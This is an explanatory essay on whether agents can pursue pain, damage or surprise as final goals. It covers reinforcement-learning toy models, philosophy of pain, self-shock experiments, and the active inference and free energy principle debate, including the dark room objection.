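An agent with the opposite reward, D(after) − D(before), gains by moving away from its set point. Its first step outwards brings a reward, so learning makes another more likely. Without discounting, gains and losses cancel as before, so its lifetime total is its final distance minus its initial distance. If it starts at the set point, moves one unit at a time and dies when it reaches distance 5, it can never earn more than 5, however long it lives. Recovering to deteriorate again doesn't help, because it loses as much on the way back as it gains on the way out.

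At distance 4, the agent takes the fatal step if that step earns reward, and dies with a total of 5. If the step earns nothing, the agent can't get more than 4 and has no reason to move. Any disturbance that pushes it one unit further then kills it. If such a push comes once every 20 steps on average, the agent will last about 20 more steps on average. An ordinary homeostatic agent that can correct one unit per step would survive the same pushes indefinitely. The reversed agent has no reason to guard against them, because it has already collected all the reward it can get, and staying alive and dying are now both worth zero by its own standard.

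Patience made the damage-seeker discussed earlier ration its injuries, but it doesn't help this agent, which gets its reward from *becoming* less healthy. It can do that only so many times before it dies or has to recover. Patience can help an agent that gets its reward from *being* unhealthy. Suppose its reward at each step is its distance from the set point, and it faces the same pushes. It can stay at distance 3 safely, because it can correct each push before the next one comes. At distance 4 it has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step. Ignoring the steps it takes to get there, staying at 3 is worth 3/(1 − γ) and staying at 4 is worth 4/(1 − 0.95γ). With γ = 0.99, these values are 300 and about 67, so the agent stays at 3. It prefers 4 only if γ is below about 0.87.

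An agent may also have a taste for something harmful alongside its ordinary needs. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the square of the distance from the set point and each portion moves the body by K, the bonus has the same effect as moving the set point by T/2K. With T = 4 and K = 1, the agent eats until it is two units past its real set point, then stops because another portion would increase the drive by more than the bonus. A taste for a harmful act could work the same way. It would leave the agent somewhat less healthy but stable, unless the bonus were large enough to move the stopping point to a fatal distance from the real set point. If that distance is 5 and K is 1, the bonus would have to be about 10.

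Keramati and Gutkin also propose that drive is equivalent to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. They assume that evolution has confined each species to a limited range of bodily states, and that states further from the set point are less probable for that species.

### Pain as a command or an evaluation

A homeostatic agent can follow all of these rules without feeling anything. Philosophers who study the feeling of pain disagree about whether the tendency to avoid it is part of what pain is. If it is, an agent whose final goal is pain might be impossible, or might at least have conflicting motives.

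The philosopher Colin Klein holds that a pain is a command to protect part of the body, much as thirst is a command to drink. On this view, the pain of a sprained ankle means something like "keep your weight off this" rather than describing the ankle. Klein distinguishes the command from the suffering that often comes with it, so there can be pains that a person doesn't mind. Some patients with brain damage have a condition called pain asymbolia. They say that a pinprick hurts but don't pull away, and may even smile. Klein thinks they react this way because they no longer care about their bodies in the way that normally makes the command motivating.

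Other philosophers, including David Bain, hold that an unpleasant pain represents the state of the body as bad for the person. Both accounts face a problem about painkillers. A command to protect the ankle, or an experience of its condition as bad, gives a person a reason to look after the ankle, but it is less clear why either should give a reason to take a pill that removes the pain without treating the ankle. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward avoid the problem by proposing that an unpleasant experience is a command about itself, with the content "less of me".

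None of these accounts makes it incoherent to want pain for its own sake. If pain is a bodily command, an agent could want to experience the command while ignoring what it commands, as a recruit may enjoy a sergeant's orders without wanting to obey them. If pain represents an injury as bad, an agent could want that experience even while believing it to be accurate. Barlassina and Hayward's view creates more tension, because the agent would be seeking an experience that pushes it to end that experience. But people often act against such a push, as a sleepy guard does by staying awake. If the push grows with the intensity of the pain and the wish for pain doesn't, the agent will seek pain only up to the intensity at which the two are equally strong.

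A definition like Spencer's, which treats pain as whatever state a creature tries to end, would rule out pain-seeking. One thought experiment challenges such definitions by imagining a man whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to stop it. If he really is in pain, then not every case of pain involves avoidance, though pain may still normally cause avoidance in his species.

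### People who choose pain

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on people who choose pain, a 2014 study by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues. They gave 55 undergraduates a mild electric shock, and 76 per cent said they would pay not to feel it again. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think, and could press a button to get another shock. Twenty-five students (45 per cent) did so, including 71 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women. Most of the 25 took one or two shocks, but one took 119 and another 190.

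Wilson's team concluded that the students found it so hard to entertain themselves with their thoughts that a shock was a relief, which would make it only a means of escape. Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, objected that most participants never pressed the button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice, so nearly all of them spent almost the whole time thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and had changed their minds as the data came in. The shock was also not clearly painful, since only 58 per cent of the students had rated it as unpleasant.

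Eder and colleagues ran four experiments with 254 participants and adjusted the shocks so that each person found them at least slightly painful. In the first, 70 people could choose between a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Sixty-two of them shocked themselves, and most tried every kind. If they had only wanted a distraction from thinking, the weakest shock would have been enough. In the third experiment, one button gave no shock, yet 88 per cent of the 34 people shocked themselves, with a median of 28 shocks. In the fourth, people were given pleasant topics to think about, unpleasant ones or none. Overall 59 per cent shocked themselves, with no significant difference between the groups.

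Eder and colleagues think that many participants were curious about the shocks. In the third and fourth experiments, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes, which fits with curiosity wearing off. The second experiment tested the idea more directly by letting people feel every kind of shock beforehand. Of these people, 80 per cent then shocked themselves, compared with 89 per cent in the first experiment. This is weak support, because with groups of 59 and 70 people, a fall at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. If people did shock themselves out of curiosity, the pain was a means to information rather than a goal. Curiosity also wouldn't explain why one participant in the second experiment pressed the buttons 605 times in 15 minutes.

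People who like hot food are closer to wanting a painful sensation for its own sake. Psychologists call it "benign masochism" when people enjoy experiences that the body treats as threats but the person knows to be safe. In one survey, 243 American students and 147 online workers rated their liking for 29 such experiences from 0 to 100. Of these people, 64 per cent rated spicy food above 50, but only 12 per cent rated brief flashes of cold pain that high. The psychologists also asked 66 of the online workers whether their favourite level of an experience was the most they could stand. Of those who answered about roller coasters, 59 per cent agreed that their favourite was the scariest they could stand, but only 24 per cent said the equivalent about painful massages. For some people and some experiences, then, liking rises with intensity until just before the experience becomes unbearable.

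This kind of enjoyment seems to depend on knowing there is no real danger. Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat leftovers containing chili but don't come to prefer them, although a few reports describe American pets that did. Nobody seems to enjoy nausea, perhaps because it is hard to be sure it is harmless. If the enjoyment depends on a belief in safety, someone who learns that a pleasant burn comes from a real injury will probably stop enjoying it.

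## The active inference argument against surprise-seeking

Keramati and Gutkin's proposal that a bodily drive is equivalent to surprisal draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes anything that lasts as if it kept its surprisal low. Active inference applies this principle to agents that perceive, plan and act. An agent that seeks surprise for its own sake would then seem to work against its own existence, but whether it does depends on which of several quantities "surprise" refers to.

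### Surprisal and free energy

The surprisal of an observation o is −ln p(o), measured in nats, where p(o) is the probability that a model assigns to o. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. An observation can have a high surprisal without startling anyone. For example, any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 13.9 nats. Surprisal also depends on the model, so the same observation can have a high surprisal for one agent and a low one for another.

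An agent usually can't calculate p(o) exactly, because its observations have hidden causes. It would have to add up the probability of the observation over every possible state of the world, which Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls obviously intractable. Variational free energy is a substitute that the agent can calculate. If q(s) is the agent's approximate belief about the hidden state s, its free energy is

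F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

E_q means an average over the belief q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the agent's belief is from the one that exact reasoning would give. Because D is never negative, F is never lower than the surprisal.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.1 chance of a fire. Its alarm rings with a probability of 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.1 if there isn't, so the probability of hearing it is 0.18, and the surprisal is 1.71. If the robot hears the alarm but doesn't change its belief, F is 2.08. Given the alarm, the exact probability of a fire is 0.5, and adopting that belief lowers F to 1.71, the lowest value that any belief can give. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that an agent that only perceives can't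 change surprisal, but one that acts can, by changing what it observes. If the robot prevents fires, it will more often observe silence, which has a surprisal of only 0.20.

### Expected free energy

To choose a plan, an agent has to evaluate observations that it hasn't made yet. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain how active inference does this. The agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, p̃(o), known as its prior preferences. The more the agent wants an observation, the more probability p̃ gives it. The expected free energy of a plan is then

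G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D[q(s|o) ‖ q(s)]],

where the averages are over the observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The first term is the average surprisal of those observations under the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs. A lower G is better, so information gain counts in a plan's favour. In the version that *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes, the agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G).

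Imagine a hungry animal whose preferences assign probability 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. It can visit a feeder that delivers food at random half the time, or open one of two boxes, knowing that one of them contains food. Either way it has an even chance of eating, so the first term is 1.20 for both plans. The animal also learns where the food is by opening a box, which lowers G by ln 2, or 0.69. G is therefore 1.20 for the feeder and 0.51 for the box, and the animal will open a box two times out of three.

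*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent formula in which G is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers, and it is 0.51 for both of the animal's plans. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the hidden state. It is 0.69 for the random feeder and zero for the box.

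### The argument from persistence

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They describe the world as a system that moves partly by fixed rules and partly at random. For something to exist over a given period, they say, it must be in a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in each of its possible states stays the same throughout.

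A marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking, for example, spends most of its time near the bottom, so positions there are probable and have low surprisal. When a shake throws it up the side, it rolls back down towards lower surprisal. It may also circle the bowl at a constant height, which leaves its surprisal unchanged. Friston and colleagues show that the average motion of any system in a steady state combines these two kinds of movement, apart from a correction term.

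Friston and colleagues then separate a thing from its surroundings by a boundary called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a single cell, the membrane might play the sensory role and the protein filaments beneath it the active one. They argue that the internal and active states of such a thing change as if to reduce free energy, so the internal states can be read as beliefs about the outside world. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" because it describes how things must behave if they are defined this way.

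An argument about goals follows naturally:

1. A system that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of states, which are therefore probable for it and have a low surprisal.
2. The system therefore acts as if it were minimising surprisal.
3. An agent that maximised surprisal would leave those states and stop existing.
4. So no lasting agent has surprise as its goal.

The argument is appealing when applied to a fish. Being on dry land is an extremely improbable state for a fish, and a fish that sought out such states would soon die.

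Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, reach a similar view by starting from mortality. They assume that an agent is part of its environment, which can therefore damage its sensors, its limbs and the policy that guides its actions. They also assume that the agent drifts towards terminal states, which it can never leave, unless it spends energy to prevent this. They propose that these two conditions produce a drive to keep the body intact and a further drive to keep doing so in as many ways as possible.

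They link the second drive to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. If an agent has four buttons and each reliably produces a different result, its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Its empowerment is zero if the buttons do nothing, or if it is in a terminal state, where no action has any effect. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high therefore has a reason to avoid death. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that endless television static would not satisfy a mortal agent's drive for information, because that drive serves the need to resist decline.

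This explains what a mortal agent must do to last, but Christov-Moore and colleagues also call persistence the fundamental drive of an embodied agent, and their two conditions don't imply that. The damage-seeker with a discount factor of 0.5 could meet both conditions and still have an even chance of dying at every step. The researchers also point out that people maintain the hardware that today's artificial agents run on, so those agents can last without a drive to maintain themselves. They present their work as a research proposal and have not yet tested it in simulations.

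### Three meanings of surprise

The third premise is plausible only if "surprise" means surprisal relative to the states in which the agent can live. In everyday use, the word more often means that something was hard to predict or that it taught the observer something. These can come apart:

| Situation | Surprisal relative to the body's usual states | Unpredictability of the next observation | Information gain |
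|---|---|---|---|
| A steady fever of 41°C | High | Low | Low |
| Watching television static from an armchair | Low | High | None |
| Opening an unlabelled parcel at home | Low | High | High |

Suppose a person's temperature is 41°C for one hour in every 100,000, or about once in 11 years. Relative to that person's usual states, the fever has a surprisal of 11.5. But someone who has had it for an hour may assign a probability of 0.99 to the next thermometer reading, which gives that reading a surprisal of only 0.01.

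Static has the opposite pattern. If a screen has 1,000 pixels and each is equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 693. A viewer who already knows that the pixels are random learns nothing from them about anything else. The average unpredictability of an observation is the sum of its expected information gain and its ambiguity, and all of the unpredictability of static is ambiguity. If the parcel is equally likely to contain any of eight things, its unpredictability is ln 8, or 2.08. Opening it shows which one it contains, so all of this is information gain.

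A viewer can watch static or parcels while its body stays within its usual range. People can read detective stories or watch a roulette wheel for hours while their temperature stays normal. The argument therefore doesn't show that an agent seeking unpredictability or information must destroy itself. Such an agent may come to harm if the most interesting things are dangerous, but agents with almost any other goal may also come to harm.

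Even for surprisal relative to the agent's own states, the argument proves less than it appears to. An agent's average surprisal over its life depends on how widely it spreads its time across states. If it divides its time equally among 10 states, the average is ln 10, or 2.3, and if it does so among 1,000 states, the average is 6.9. Both agents are in a steady state, and if all the states are survivable, the second is no closer to death than the first. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their equations apply to both kinds of steady state, and that they assume a narrow range only later, to describe living things. The "limited set of states" in the first premise is therefore an additional assumption about organisms. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) makes this assumption explicitly by describing persistence as maintaining a low-entropy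 distribution, one concentrated on relatively few states.

A state can also be improbable and harmless, such as winning a lottery, or probable and harmful, such as a daily smoker having smoke in their lungs. The agent from the previous section gets its reward from being unhealthy and, if it is patient, stays three units from its healthy set point. It spends most of its time there, so ill health has the lowest surprisal of any state for it. The free energy principle describes this agent as well as it describes a healthy animal. The agent can't keep visiting states that kill it, but that is true by the definition of death.

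### Disputes over the second premise

The division of motion into rolling downhill and circling applies to a whole system, including the agent and its surroundings. The second premise, that the agent's own part of the system moves so as to lower the agent's surprisal, is stronger. Critics have concentrated on this step. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, gave counterexamples to the version Friston published in 2013. They showed that, without further assumptions, having a Markov blanket doesn't guarantee that a system's motion takes the required form.

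Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which certain parts of the system don't act directly on one another. They accepted that earlier work had not made this explicit. In their view, the counterexamples invalidate one way of writing the equations but not the assumptions behind the result.

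The circling motion causes a further difficulty. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the step seems to require that this motion never links the internal, active, sensory and external states with one another, which is an extremely strong condition. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley studied simple linear systems and found that very few meet both this condition and the requirement for a blanket. In those that do, perception and action must be symmetric, which would be highly unusual for a living system.

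Heins and Da Costa replied in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), which extended the analysis to nonlinear systems and suggested that blankets may be common where parts interact only with their near neighbours, as they often do in physical space. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), which agreed that the critics had found an ambiguity in the equation for how a system's most likely state moves, but argued that they had misunderstood how surprisal relates to free energy.

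It remains unclear how many real agents meet the conditions, and even an agent that meets them might not contain a model of the world or try to reduce anything. The principle, as stated in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (2025), is that a system that stays near its characteristic states "looks as if" it is minimising free energy. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns that free energy equals surprisal under exact inference as a matter of algebra, so the equation is no evidence that a particular system updates beliefs or minimises free energy. The marble rolls towards lower surprisal without having a goal. The fish argument survives these criticisms because a fish that keeps leaving the water will die whether or not its behaviour can be interpreted as inference.

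### Writing a utility function as preferences

The conclusion of the argument is about goals, so it matters which goals active inference can represent. Any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes can be turned into prior preferences by making the probability of each outcome proportional to exp(u):

p̃(o) = exp(u(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u) over all outcomes.

The surprisal of an outcome under these preferences is −u(o) + ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, the plan with the lowest expected surprisal is also the plan with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent gives a utility of 0 to staying unhurt, 1 to a bruise and 2 to a broken arm. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Reversing the signs gives an agent that dislikes injury:

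| Outcome | Utility for the injury-seeker | Preference | Utility for the injury-avoider | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bruise | 1 | 0.24 | −1 | 0.24 |
| Broken arm | 2 | 0.67 | −2 | 0.09 |

Both sets of preferences are valid probability distributions, and nothing in the mathematics makes one better than the other. In the theory's terms, the injury-seeker breaks its arm to avoid surprise, because for it a broken arm has a surprisal of 0.41 and staying unhurt has a surprisal of 2.41.

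The connection with ordinary reward is well known in the field. Friston and colleagues suggest interpreting low surprisal as high value, in the sense used in reinforcement learning and economics. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) proves that, if certain quantities are matched, minimising one form of free energy is equivalent to maximising the objective of soft actor-critic. This standard reinforcement learning method rewards an agent for achieving its goal and for keeping its actions varied.

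The conversion fails if an agent values every extra paperclip equally and there is no limit to how many it could make, because the sum Z is then infinite and no such distribution exists. The conversion also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Multiplying every utility by ten makes no difference to an ordinary utility maximiser, but an agent that minimises expected free energy weighs utility against information. With the utilities in the table, it would give up one unit of utility for one nat of information. After the multiplication, the same loss would count as ten units, so the agent would want ten nats in return.

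Even a liking for surprise can be a prior preference, provided the surprise is measured against a fixed model. Suppose yesterday's weather forecast gave probabilities of 0.7 for sun, 0.2 for rain and 0.1 for snow, and the agent's utility for each outcome is that outcome's surprisal under the forecast. Its prior preferences are then 0.09 for sun, 0.30 for rain and 0.61 for snow. The agent prefers weather that was unlikely under the forecast, and it can pursue this goal by minimising surprisal under its own preferences.

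An agent can't prefer the observations that it least prefers. This contradiction resembles the one in seeking negative reward, and it applies to every kind of agent. If an agent's preferences define surprisal, then "no agent seeks surprisal" is true whatever the agent wants, even if it wants injury.

A modeller can make the theory exclude more goals by choosing the preferences in advance. In Kenny's account, a biological agent predicts that its future sensations will come from its steady-state distribution and acts to make those predictions come true. If that distribution belongs to a healthy animal, a pain-seeker doesn't fit the model. But this only excludes pain-seeking in healthy animals, and an engineer could give a robot a different distribution.

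### Where the value of information comes from

Converting a utility function into preferences reproduces only the first term of expected free energy. The second term rewards information gain, so if agents had to minimise expected free energy to last, they would have to seek one kind of surprise. Friston argued for a link between lasting and minimising expected free energy in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), which presents expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state. Lowering the bound would then help to keep the surprisal low.

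Millidge and colleagues dispute this. They point out that subtracting information gain usually makes expected free energy a lower bound on expected surprisal under the agent's preferences, so lowering expected free energy needn't lower that surprisal. Suppose the hungry animal could spend its time studying a map that shows which of eight places has food. It would certainly find no food while studying, which has a surprisal of 2.30, but it would gain ln 8, or 2.08, in information. If the information is all it cares about in the map, G is 0.22, much lower than the feeder's 1.20. The animal would probably study the map, even though its expected surprisal would almost double.

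They also derive what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy to the future, in which information gain counts against a plan. An agent that minimised this quantity would try to get what it wants while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy is the same quantity minus information gain, so they conclude that its reward for exploration is there "by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy. They propose a third quantity, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants, which also rewards information gain.

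Proponents give a different derivation. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) starts from the probabilities of whole paths through time and finds that, for a certain class of systems, the most likely paths look as if they maximise expected information gain and minimise expected cost. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still relies on this derivation. The derivation applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and it describes how they appear to behave, so it doesn't show that an agent lacking curiosity would cease to exist.

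Other recent work obtains the reward for information by adding to the agent's model. A theorem in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) shows that minimising ordinary variational free energy produces this reward if the model also contains suitable prior beliefs. A 2026 paper of the same title calls these beliefs epistemic priors. The resulting objective combines expected free energy with a penalty for changing beliefs. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) finds that expected free energy is not itself a proper variational free energy, but can be recovered by placing constraints on the Bethe free energy, an approximation that breaks a large model into small connected parts.

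Kenny does not use expected free energy. His agent treats future states and observations as more hidden variables and uses a single divergence for both perception and action. He also separates active inference from the free energy principle, arguing that an agent can infer its future sensations without assuming any general law about things that last. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, had already shown that active inference works with other objectives in place of expected free energy, including empowerment and the pursuit of knowledge.

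A designer can therefore choose how much an agent values information, just like its other preferences. Some versions of active inference make an agent curious and others don't, and we can't tell which version describes an agent just because it has lasted.

### Predictive processors and planning

In a LessWrong post, lsusr made a related argument directly against the orthogonality thesis, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce its errors. If such a system is connected to muscles, lsusr argued, it will learn to move in ways that make its input more predictable. On this view, the system has the goal of minimising surprise before anyone gives it a goal, and any other goal must be compatible with that. From this, lsusr concluded that predictive processors are "non-orthogonal". People still seek novelty, lsusr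 suggested, because dopamine also reinforces behaviour that evolution favoured, which is how someone can come to enjoy gambling.

A commenter replied that training a system to reduce its prediction error is different from giving it a plan to reduce future error. For example, the first stage of a language model's training adjusts it to better predict the next piece of text, but doesn't directly reward it for making the world's text easier to predict. A system might develop such plans by accident, but the commenter argued that the training doesn't select for them. lsusr accepted that the model in the post only makes local adjustments and doesn't plan, unless more complex machinery happens to emerge.

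The distinction also means that a single agent can have both tendencies. One part can learn to predict as accurately as possible, while a planner with a separate goal chooses actions that lead to observations the first part predicts badly. Some engineers build novelty-seeking agents this way.

lsusr then offered a narrower claim. Training can teach a neural network to play chess or build cars, but it can't teach the network to maximise the same error that the training is reducing. The commenter agreed, but compared this to the fact that no agent can try to minimise its own utility function. Such limits are the same at every level of intelligence, so they don't show that more intelligent agents have fewer goals open to them. The commenter did accept that the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis has some exceptions, such as an agent that prefers to behave unintelligently.

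The commenter complained more broadly that free energy minimisation can explain any behaviour after the fact. Taken at face value, the theory suggests that animals should prefer dark, quiet rooms. Adding reinforcement learning can explain why they don't, but such an addition could make a bad theory fit the evidence as easily as a good one. lsusr answered that evolution also works by adding patches to simple systems. Brains may have evolved that way, but this weakens the case for non-orthogonality, because a brain with a second learning system can acquire goals that it would never have acquired by minimising surprise alone.

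## The dark room objection and the replies to it

If living things act to keep their surprisal low, it seems they should find a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected happens, and stay there until they starve. Animals instead explore, play and look for food. This mismatch is the basis of the dark room objection. The objection also threatens to reverse the argument from persistence, because the agent that avoids surprise would be the one that destroys itself.

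### Thornton's dilemma and Friston's answer

In 2012 Thornton, Friston and Clark published *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a dialogue in which each argues for a different view. Thornton, who speaks for information theory, begins by noting that surprisal depends on a model. Someone who goes to a football match and is surprised to find the players running around the edge of the pitch can remove the surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting. A theory that explains behaviour as reducing surprise must then explain where such interpretations come from.

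Thornton sees a dilemma here. If the agent has no interpretation and takes the probability of each sensation from how often it has occurred, it does best to go to the least stimulating place it can find and stay there. If the agent may have any interpretation at all, the dark room is no longer a problem, because we can always credit the agent with a model that makes leaving unsurprising. But that makes the theory true by definition.

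Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. An unchanging room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations. The free energy principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprisal of the sensations given the agent's model m, which includes the body and its evolved expectations. An empty football ground provides little stimulation, but it surprises someone who has come to watch a match. Likewise, an agent that expects a rich environment will find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave animals stay in the dark because they expect it.

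Suppose an agent's model gives each observation a probability of 0.9 of being light and 0.1 of being dark, while a cave animal's model has these probabilities reversed. The table shows how much surprisal each accumulates, in nats per observation:

| Surroundings | Entropy of the observations | Surprisal for the agent that expects light | Surprisal for the cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
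| Lit 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Always lit | 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The dark room has no entropy, but the first agent's surprisal is seven times as high there as in the varied world. Friston's reply therefore answers the objection as Thornton first states it. But the table also shows that this agent's surprisal is lowest in a room where the light never goes out, which is a new problem. An agent that minimises average surprisal under a fixed list of probabilities will always prefer an unchanging supply of whatever it considers most likely.

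Friston's models are richer than such a list because they also predict change. If an agent expects night to follow day with a probability of 0.99, its surprisal is 4.61 nats when night fails to arrive and 0.01 nats when it arrives on time. That agent would leave the bright room because its model includes day and night, but the instruction to minimise surprisal did not put them there.

Thornton develops this point with four imaginary robots that film a football match. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. Another expects to see blobs and does nothing. A third assigns plain colour a low probability, so it wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch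 and flees. Thornton concludes that almost any behaviour could count as reducing surprise.

Friston answers that evolution or a designer would choose among the robots, and that only one model has the lowest average free energy in any given environment. Clark, the philosopher in the dialogue, objects that a wood contains many species, each of which avoids for a time the states that would end it. Another difficulty is that choosing models by average surprisal alone would favor an animal that sits in the dark and expects darkness with a probability of 0.999. Its surprisal is 0.001, far below the 0.33 of the light-expecting agent in its ordinary surroundings. The animal loses if it starves, but starvation is surprising only under a model that already expects food.

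Friston accepts some circularity, saying that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and compares this to the circularity in saying that fit organisms are those that survive. The comparison is fair, but the circularity means that the theory can identify which goals suit a creature's way of life only after something else has determined which ways of life are possible.

### Why hunger is not enough

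The objection returned in 2020 in a series of short letters. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) raised it against predictive processing, especially the ambitious claim that reducing prediction error explains everything the mind does.

The natural response is that hunger would soon drive anyone out of the room. Sun and Firestone quote Colin Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets worse until the person dies. An agent that cares only about predicting correctly therefore has no reason to avoid starving.

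Whether Klein's point succeeds depends on which probabilities define surprise. Lasting hunger, like the steady fever described earlier, is easy to forecast but improbable by another measure, here the agent's prior preferences. The agent will leave the room if it minimises surprisal relative to those preferences, but it may well stay if it minimises surprisal relative to its forecast.

Friston had suggested that people leave dark rooms because they do not expect to be in them. Sun and Firestone agree that a prediction about oneself could get an agent out of the room, but they compare this explanation to one given by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that rewards explain all behaviour. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reward themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false or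 so flexible that it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone worry that "we dance because we predict that we won't stay still" has the same defect.

They also ask why a prediction should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by drinking or, perhaps more easily, by no longer predicting it. People can revise even the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty", as those on a religious fast or a hunger strike do. A fixed prediction with enough exceptions to cover them would only describe their behaviour after the fact.

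### Optimistic predictions

*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) replies that an agent's predictions about itself have to be optimistic. During a famine, the body keeps predicting an adequate glucose level, and the mismatch with the actual level drives the search for food. When planning, the agent assumes that it will observe the outcome it wants and works out which actions would most reliably produce it.

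Those who reply to the objection use precision, the confidence an agent attaches to a prediction or a sensation, to explain why the agent acts instead of revising its prediction. Suppose an agent predicts a blood glucose level of 5 but senses a level of 3. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the sensation, the best combined estimate is 4.8, so the agent continues to predict almost 5 and has to eat to remove the mismatch. If the sensation has nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is 3.2, and most of the mismatch disappears without a meal. High precision therefore makes a prediction behave like a goal instead of a belief.

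This explains fasting better than a prediction that can't be revised does. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a hunger striker temporarily gives more precision to a political or social expectation than to signals from the stomach. Their account also allows a prediction to move from one role to the other. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics and then finds she isn't may change her expectation of herself instead of working to fulfil it.

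Optimism makes an agent's estimates inaccurate. The hungry agent in the example estimates its glucose at 4.8 when its senses indicate 3. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) had already questioned whether accuracy should be the standard. They studied the problem with a simulated agent and traced the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. A thermostat shows how an inaccurate prediction can be useful. If we describe its setting of 20 degrees as a prediction, the prediction is false in a cold room, and the thermostat heats the room because of the error.

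A thermostat follows a wrong setting as reliably as a right one. If it were set to 60°C, it would heat the room until nobody could live in it. Similarly, precision explains how strongly a prediction drives action but doesn't restrict what the prediction is about, so a mechanism that can make an agent pursue food through a famine could also make it pursue injury.

### Curiosity over the long run

A different reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent that has to keep its prediction error low for a long time should learn about its surroundings, even if exploring them increases the error for a while. They argue that such an agent minimises expected free energy, which counts information gain in a plan's favour.

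In the example of light and dark, this means the agent no longer prefers the bright room. If the agent can tell for certain from each observation whether its surroundings are lit, it gains 0.33 nats of information per observation in the varied world. This cancels the surprisal, so the expected free energy is zero. The bright room provides no information and scores 0.11, while the dark room scores 2.30. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers the varied world.

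Seth and colleagues say in their letter that the reward for information arises naturally from the mathematics. Yet three of the four also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which concluded that this reward is there by construction. If that is right, the letter describes an agent that would leave the dark room, but doesn't show that every agent that minimises surprise would do so.

Some ordinary human behaviour is also hard to explain by long-run curiosity. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, mention people who replay a favourite song, and terminally ill patients who finally take an exciting trip. People learn little from replaying a song they know well, and the patients have little time to use what they learn on the trip. Sun and Firestone add that "the long run" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and that a theory that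 allows any of these could fit almost any result. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, and had described the free energy principle as an untestable framework for generating hypotheses.

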